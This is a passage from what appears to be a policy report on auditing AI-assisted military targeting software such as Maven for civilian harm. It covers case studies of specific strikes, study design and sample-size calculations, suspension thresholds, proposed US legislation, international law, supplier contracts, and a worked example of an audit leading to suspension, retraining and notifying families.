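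It is also unknown how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. If it contributed to one strike in ten and halved the risk in those strikes, from 14 to 7 per cent, the overall rate would fall only to 13.3 per cent, a change too small to detect in 153 strikes. A harmful effect could be just as hard to detect. Manson reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, but that figure may not apply to Somalia, because their developers had trained them on thousands of hours of video from there.

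### Two strikes with a reported link to AI

Individual cases can show how software contributes to a death, which totals cannot. They depend on someone having recorded what the software did.

#### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was directed at the compound. According to Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

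Helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle, killing his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, with Manson's book.

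If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and may have made no mistake. The fatal error was to treat the vehicle as a threat, and the public account does not establish whether the software suggested that or people inferred it. Yet without the detection, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there. An audit that counted only false detections would record this as a success for the software. To find out what went wrong, an investigator would need the label on the screen, the video the commander and crew saw, and a record of how long they had to check who was inside.

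#### Al-Qaim, 2024

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three American troops in Jordan. One strike destroyed a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student whom Airwars and The Independent later identified. He had come out of his house after hearing the noise and was standing metres from the car.

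That month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify the night's targets. When reporters asked about al-Rawi two years later, Central Command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

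The first answer might mean only that nobody had looked. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), Jessica Dorsey infers from the second answer that the military does not keep records of how it selected targets. But records may exist that the spokesperson's office could not get. An auditor with access could find out by comparing the time and coordinates of the strike with the target list for that night, and then asking for the decision record.

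The official report covering 2024 describes a "significant amount of reliable information" about the strike, including a clear view from airborne sensors. The unit involved interviewed no witnesses and did not visit the site. Al-Rawi's brother Anmar, who identified the remains, could have told investigators where he had been standing. The military sent the family a short letter of condolence that did not explain what had happened. Anmar says it has paid them nothing.

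Proof that Maven proposed the car would not show that the proposal was wrong. The car could have been a lawful target and al-Rawi a bystander whom planners failed to foresee. In that case, investigators should examine the casualty estimate and the last check of the street. Central Command says it found no errors in the vetting of the target or in the estimate. If so, it should be able to explain how a correctly followed procedure missed a man standing beside the car.

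### Designing a better comparison

To measure AI's effect on civilian harm, a force has to log what the software did in every strike. The log should record separately whether software detected the target, nominated it, chose the weapon, estimated the casualties or only displayed a map, because a single "AI used" checkbox would not distinguish these uses.

Strikes without AI may be too rare to form a comparison group, as they probably were in Iran. A force can instead compare different uses of AI, or test one new tool at a time. Suppose twelve similar units are due to receive software that warns of nearby clinics, one unit each month. If the force chooses the order at random, it can fairly compare the units that have the software with those still waiting. A commander might object to withholding a tool that could save lives, but the test would not add any delay to the existing delivery schedule.

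#### Comparing like with like

Without a draw, analysts have to match strikes by place, weapon and type of target. These invented results show why.

| Strikes that harmed civilians | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| In towns | 45 of 300 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| In open country | 2 of 100 (2%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| All strikes | 47 of 400 (12%) | 32 of 400 (8%) |

Strikes with AI harmed civilians more often overall because the force used AI mostly in towns, where any strike is more dangerous to civilians. Within each setting, strikes with AI harmed civilians less often than strikes without it. A real study would also match strikes on time of day and on whether staff had planned them in advance.

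Matching can also hide a benefit. If the software recommends smaller bombs, and analysts compare only strikes that used the same bomb, they remove the improvement they want to measure. They should report results with and without matching on the weapon. Matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences, such as a commander's habit of giving the hardest cases to the unit with the best software. Because matching compares individual strikes, it does not show whether units with the software carried out more of them, so analysts also have to report that.

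#### Fixing the outcome

The force should write down what counts as harm before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if injuries rose and deaths fell, an analyst who wanted the software to succeed could decide that only deaths mattered. A workable main outcome is whether a strike killed or injured any civilian within 30 days. The number of deaths should be a second outcome, since a yes-or-no measure counts the strike on the school in Minab the same as a strike that injured one person.

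Investigators must look equally hard at every strike in the study, including those that nobody has complained about. If there is more video of strikes that used AI, investigators may find more of their victims, which would make the software seem more dangerous than it is. As far as possible, the people who assess the harm should not know which strikes used AI.

#### How many strikes the study needs

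Let *p*₁ be the share of strikes that harm civilians without the software and *p*₂ the share with it. A standard formula gives

strikes in each group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two common choices, a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. To detect a fall from 10 to 5 per cent, the study needs 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 strikes in each group. Detecting a fall from 10 to 8 per cent would take about 3,200 in each.

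A study needs more strikes when investigators miss cases of civilian harm. If they find only half of the strikes that harmed civilians, a fall in the true rate from 10 to 5 per cent appears as a fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and detecting it takes about 900 strikes in each group. The strikes must also be independent of one another, so forty bombs dropped on one base in one night cannot be counted as forty strikes.

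Airwars' analysis of Somalia covered 217 strikes, so it would have been too small even with perfect records. The Iran campaign had more than enough strikes, but the work of investigating them would be the obstacle. If each of 860 strikes took one person five working days, the study would need about 20 people for a year.

### The people and records needed for the count

The Pentagon recently had enough specialists to staff such a study. In 2022, after scrutiny of civilian deaths in earlier US operations, it launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan to track, investigate and reduce harm, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. It also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and a December 2023 instruction required regional commands to maintain teams that assess harm and archive the data.

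Much of this is gone. The centre had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to an official report described in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). An unnamed official told The Intercept that Central Command's ten-person team was down to one person, who still had 15 cases from Yemen to finish. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) found that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, possibly in violation of federal law, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

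The centre's former head of harm assessments thought the inspector general had understated the damage. Just Security notes that many of the findings match earlier research on how the plan worked under the previous administration, so the cuts since 2025 do not explain every weakness.

In May 2026 Admiral Cooper told senators that Central Command had one active investigation of civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran. Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war until the April ceasefire. Cooper also said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) points out that the Pentagon had stopped funding a database that could have helped it do so.

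These cuts could distort later studies of AI's effect on civilians. With fewer people to assess reports, the military will probably confirm fewer deaths. If the official count falls for this reason while the use of Maven grows, the software may appear to have made strikes safer. Analysts who compare official figures across these years should therefore report how many incidents the military assessed and how many it left open.

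The United States publishes an annual count of civilian casualties, which Airwars says few other militaries do. Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, find that the latest count omits dozens of victims. Outsiders can discover such gaps only because they can compare the official list with their own.

Britain has a weaker record. It bombed Islamic State for more than three years before acknowledging, in 2018, that one of its strikes had killed a civilian. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans to automate more of its targeting. The ministry could investigate a random sample of past strikes now, so that it has a baseline before the new software is in use.

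## Who can require an audit and act on its findings

An auditor who finds that targeting software keeps nominating clinics as targets usually has no power to switch it off. The finding protects civilians only if someone is required to have the audit done, the auditor can get the evidence, and a person with authority must respond. The public needs to learn enough to judge that response, and victims need a way to get an explanation and compensation. In the United States, different institutions hold these powers.

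| Power | Who holds it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring an audit | Congress, by law; the president or defence secretary, by order | A later president or secretary can withdraw an order |
| Obtaining evidence | The Pentagon's inspector general, the GAO and congressional committees | The defence secretary can block some of the inspector general's audits |
| Suspending the software | Commanders, the defence secretary and the president; Congress, by withholding money | Those who can act fastest are also the software's users |
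| Disclosing the findings | Mainly the Pentagon | Officials can delay a report, as they reportedly did after Minab |
| Redress | Mainly the Pentagon, through voluntary payments | Families have no right to a payment |

The defence secretary may stop an inspector general's audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he judges that national security requires it, though Congress must then receive his reasons. An audit of targeting software would need such material, so he could stop it on these grounds.

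Redress is even weaker. The Foreign Claims Act, under which the United States pays for damage its forces do abroad, does not cover damage from combat. Congress has separately authorised up to $3 million a year for condolence payments, but the Pentagon can decline to make them, and it can make them without admitting that it broke the law.

### When a finding should stop the software

Officials should decide in advance how many errors require a suspension. Otherwise they will have to argue about the number during a campaign, with people who are waiting for the next target list.

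Suppose a force decides that at most 5 per cent of the buildings its software nominates may be civilian, and an auditor checks 200 nominations a month. Software exactly at the limit would average ten errors per sample, but the number will vary by chance. The table compares two possible rules.

| Suspend if the sample contains | Chance of suspending software that is wrong 5% of the time | Chance of suspending software that is wrong 10% of the time |
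|---|---|---|
| 11 errors or more | 42% | 99% |
| 16 errors or more | 4% | 86% |

The stricter rule would suspend acceptable software in about five months of the year, and the looser one would miss bad software in about one month in seven. A larger sample would reduce both errors.

Monthly samples are too slow to catch the worst errors. After a confirmed attack on a school or clinic, the force should stop the software from nominating similar buildings until someone finds the cause.

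A suspension can be limited to one function. Maven displays maps and searches for protected sites as well as ranking buildings, so shutting down the whole platform could put civilians in more danger. The force could stop only the ranking, return to an earlier version, or require evidence from a second source. It also has to check what staff will use instead. If they nominate just as many targets from older maps, the suspension may harm more civilians than continuing to use the software would.

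### The 2026 Senate bills

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills that would put parts of this system into law. Just Security compares the bills, and the table shows what they would give an auditor.

| Sponsors | Testing | Records and incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Throughout a system's life | Monitoring and reporting after deployment |
| Schiff | In realistic conditions, with civilians present | Records of target selection and operators' actions; a central store of incidents |
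| Slotkin | Error rates, as a condition for waiving a ban | Little, because the bill consists almost entirely of bans |
| Gillibrand | Before a senior official approves use | Logs for investigators; incident reports from suppliers |
| Kelly | Of features that help people understand and oversee a system | Records of targeting decisions; a collection of incident reports |
| Kelly and Cotton | Of how AI affects its users' performance | Outside the bill's subject |

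Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), fits advisory software best. It classes AI that supports lethal targeting decisions, expressly including target recommendation, as "high-consequence". Before the Pentagon used such software in operations, an official at least as senior as an under secretary would have to confirm in writing that the software had undergone realistic tests and a legal review, and that it had a list of known failures and a system of logs.

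The Pentagon would also have to notify two congressional committees 15 days before first deploying a category of such software, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because the duty applies to categories, Congress might be told about the first target-ranking program but not later ones. The bill would give an accountable decision-maker the "authority and practical ability" to pause the software, but it sets no error rate or death toll at which that person must do so.

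Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), goes furthest on civilians. Tests would have to include "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". Operators would get prompt feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data, which could have alerted them to the warehouse's six-year-old database entry. But the bill permits, rather than requires, testers to check whether operators have enough time to reject advice. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapon systems with no autonomous mode from review by senior officials. Advisory software would probably escape that review even if it counts as part of a weapon system.

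Another gap in the bill is its definition of an "unintended engagement" as one that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. An officer who approves an attack on a school because a database lists it as a naval store intends to hit that building, so a lawyer could argue that the attack does not qualify. A better definition would include any attack on a target that turns out to be something other than what the force believed.

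The senators broadly agree on banning AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, AI surveillance of people in the United States, and lethal force without meaningful human judgement, but they differ on exceptions. Elissa Slotkin would let the defence secretary waive the lethal force ban in extraordinary circumstances. One condition is that the AI errs no more often than trained operators. Chris Coons and Jack Reed would exempt some systems from review if the secretary finds them safer and more reliable than the alternatives, people supervise them continuously, and Congress does not object. None of the three bans covers software that recommends a target to a person.

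### The defence authorization bills

Senators used the 2027 version of the annual defence authorization bill to advance these proposals. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows Coons and Reed's bill, includes substantial parts of Kelly's, and also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

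Section 1647 of the draft covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Officials would review a system's design, including the risk to "nontargets", and review the system again before forces used it. The Pentagon would keep records of target selection data and logic, and a repository of incidents, including near misses. The draft bans the same three uses as Slotkin's bill but does not include her waiver. Section 1653 would require regulations that keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

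The House took a lighter approach. Section 1502 would create a programme to report, track, analyse and remediate AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee. Section 1524 contains the plan, described earlier, to extend Directive 3000.09 to advisory software, and would require rules on testing, auditability and human intervention.

The House wording covers advisory software more clearly because it mentions target development and the choice of weapons. But it lets the Pentagon set the standards by directive, which is easier to change than a law, so the Senate's version would give an auditor a more secure legal basis. A bill that combined the House's scope with the Senate's duties would be stronger than either version.

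Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee. The U.S. House of Representatives text of 8 December has a section on deputy directors for the Pentagon's operational test office and the availability of its annual reports. Sections 1502, 1524, 1647 and 1653 are proposals from the summer, and an auditor can rely on them only as far as the final act includes them.

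The Institute for Law & AI notes that the 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. Auditors can already ask for that framework and check whether it measures harm to civilians.

### What the bills leave out

Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess an AI system's likely effect on civilians before using it. The bills also do not require reviews after a strike to establish whether AI contributed to civilian harm. Kelly's bill would write the Pentagon's civilian-harm office into law, but it does not connect that office to the bill's rules on AI.

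An assessment before use could be short. For the software that ranks warehouses, it would list the kinds of local civilian building that resemble rocket stores, the number of nominations planned each month, and the share that tests suggest will be wrong. If the force plans 1,200 nominations a month and the error rate is 5 per cent, it should expect 60 wrong ones and would have to show that it has enough reviewers to find them.

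When investigators assess a strike afterward, they could also ask what the software did and whether the attack would have gone ahead without it. They may not be able to answer the second question, but recording "unknown" would be more useful than leaving AI out of the file. None of the US assessments that Airwars has read mention AI.

The bills also set no limit on the pace of attacks. They barely address the use of force outside armed conflict, where human rights law applies and killing is much harder to justify. Just Security cites the example of US attacks on suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the Pacific, which have killed more than 200 people. In October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final act.

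### International proposals and binding law

No treaty requires a state to let outsiders audit its targeting software. The law on attacks binds every state, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review new weapons, but not to publish the results. A state that violates the protocol is liable to pay compensation "if the case demands", but the protocol provides no court where an injured civilian could claim it. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence.

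Diplomats are discussing military AI in two UN forums. In Geneva, government experts had until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. Most advisory software falls outside their mandate, and they decide by consensus, so one government can block a text. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI more broadly, which asked states for their views. The resolution is not binding, and Russia and North Korea voted against it.

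In 2023 the president of the ICRC and the UN secretary-general called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Human Rights Watch also wants a treaty, with meaningful human control as its central requirement. For decision support, the ICRC's main demand is that software inform human judgement without replacing it. An auditor can test for that, for example by planting errors, but this demand does not oblige any force to allow the test.

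States' positions on regulating autonomous weapons only partly follow their alliances. Pakistan has sought a ban for more than a decade, India considers a treaty premature, and Russia argues that existing law is enough. China favours a ban in principle, but only on weapons so autonomous that nobody could stop them once activated, so the ban would not cover most systems that forces are likely to build. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported.

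Governments have accepted more in non-binding texts. About 60 countries, not including China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and China and the United States were not among them. An auditor can still quote such a text, or the US-led declaration of 2023, to a government that endorsed it.

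### Supplier contracts

Companies that supply AI can restrict its use through their contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to prohibit using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate.

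According to Just Security, the Pentagon rejected the safeguards, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The company sued over its designation, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

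Both sides had a reasonable argument. Voters cannot remove a company's directors, and a military force that relied on those directors' judgement would have different rules for each supplier. But a company that knows its product is unreliable for some task has good reason to refuse to sell it for that task. The dispute also shows that a supplier's refusal gives little protection when the customer can go elsewhere. Neither of Anthropic's conditions would have stopped people from using Claude for advice on targets, or required anyone to audit that advice.

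A government can write more useful contract terms itself. Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would require suppliers of the most important models to report theft or tampering within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. The clause would apply to new contracts 30 days after the bill became law, and the Pentagon would have to add it to existing contracts within 90 days. But the list of reportable incidents does not mention civilian harm. The required recipients include Cyber Command and the procurement chief, but not the staff who investigate civilian deaths. A supplier that discovered its model mistook clinics for rocket stores might therefore be unsure whether to report it, and to whom.

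Governments that export targeting software could make an audit a condition of the sale. Just Security finds no US transfer standards for military AI comparable to those for conventional arms. Export rules can strongly affect what a company offers. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both models for all users.

### The military case against outside audits

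The usual objection to outside audits is that they could reveal what the software looks for, which would help an enemy evade it. Using auditors with security clearances and writing a separate report for the public reduces this risk, although each additional person who reads a secret file adds some. The objection applies much less to publishing that an audit took place, how many cases it covered and how many were wrong.

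Audits can also cause delay. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but that controls should not constrain it unnecessarily. He expects that loosening restrictions quickly enough as the software improves will be difficult. A force could write the loosening into its rules, for example by sampling every three months instead of monthly after six good results. Most audit work uses past nominations, so it need not delay the next attack. The risk of delay is a strong argument against auditing a missile defence system that troops need immediately, but a weak one against auditing Maven, which US forces have used for years.

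Supporters of faster adoption add that enemies will not audit their own software and will gain an advantage. Whether they do depends on what the audit finds. A force that bombs food stores by mistake wastes aircraft and munitions as well as killing civilians, so correcting the error helps it fight. But a more cautious model may miss real rocket stores, and the auditor should report how many it misses. An enemy might also invent civilian deaths to trigger a suspension, which is a reason to count only confirmed cases towards the threshold.

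Commanders and elected officials, rather than auditors, answer for the conduct of a war, so officials should set the threshold, and a commander should be able to override a suspension in an emergency. The override could expire after two days, and the commander could report it, with reasons, to the legislative committee that oversees the force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that in ordinary planning many specialists check one another's work, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how AI reaches its decisions. His point favours some outside check. If software replaces some of those specialists, the force also loses their objections.

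### One finding, from suspension to notice

Suppose an auditor samples 200 of the 1,200 storage buildings that a force's software nominated in April. Analysts who haven't seen the software's scores check new images and aid organisations' records. They find that 18 of the 200 buildings held food or medicine. The force had agreed to suspend the software if the sample contained 16 errors or more. The 9 per cent error rate suggests about 108 wrong nominations in the month, though the true number could be between 70 and 165.

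The auditor tells the commander that afternoon. The force stops the software from nominating storage buildings and takes the pending ones off the strike list until someone has rechecked them. Drone feeds and the search for protected sites keep running. Analysts nominate storage buildings by hand, at 12 a day instead of 40. When a drone films soldiers loading rockets at one of the buildings taken off the list, an analyst nominates it again on that evidence, and the commander can approve the attack without the software.

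According to the decision records, 13 of the 18 buildings had scored highly because lorries arrived at night. Aid organisations had switched to night deliveries in March, after shelling made the road too dangerous by day. Engineers retrain the model with examples of such deliveries. The other five errors came from old database entries, which retraining cannot fix, so the force now requires a recent image for every store.

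Testers run both versions on 400 buildings from towns that were absent from the training data.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian stores nominated, out of 300 | 36 | 6 |
| Rocket stores nominated, out of 100 | 90 | 84 |

In April, 9 in every 100 nominations were wrong. The new version makes a sixth as many wrong nominations and 84/90 as many right ones. That gives 1.5 wrong for every 85 right, or just under 2 per cent, assuming the test buildings resemble those the software will be used on. The new version also misses six more rocket stores in every hundred, and the commander assigns a drone team to look for them.

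The force resumes using the software in June, with two people checking each nomination for the first month. Three of the next 200 nominations are wrong. Even allowing for chance, the true error rate is probably below the 5 per cent limit, so the force goes back to one reviewer. It also sends the finding to every other unit that uses the same model.

Meanwhile, investigators examine all 140 of the April nominations that the force attacked before the suspension. Nine of the attacks hit civilian stores and killed 14 people. In two of the nine, an officer had dismissed a warning about old data without looking at it, and the auditor refers both to legal investigators.

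An officer contacts each family in its own language, or asks an aid organisation to do so if a message from the force could endanger the family. The officer explains that the force bombed the store because it wrongly believed there were rockets inside, that software had mistaken food deliveries for military ones, and that a person had approved the attack. The officer also explains how to dispute the findings and how to claim a payment, which the family can receive even if the attack was lawful, and asks whether anyone else was hurt. One family names a driver who was unloading flour that night and is not on the force's list, so investigators reopen the case.
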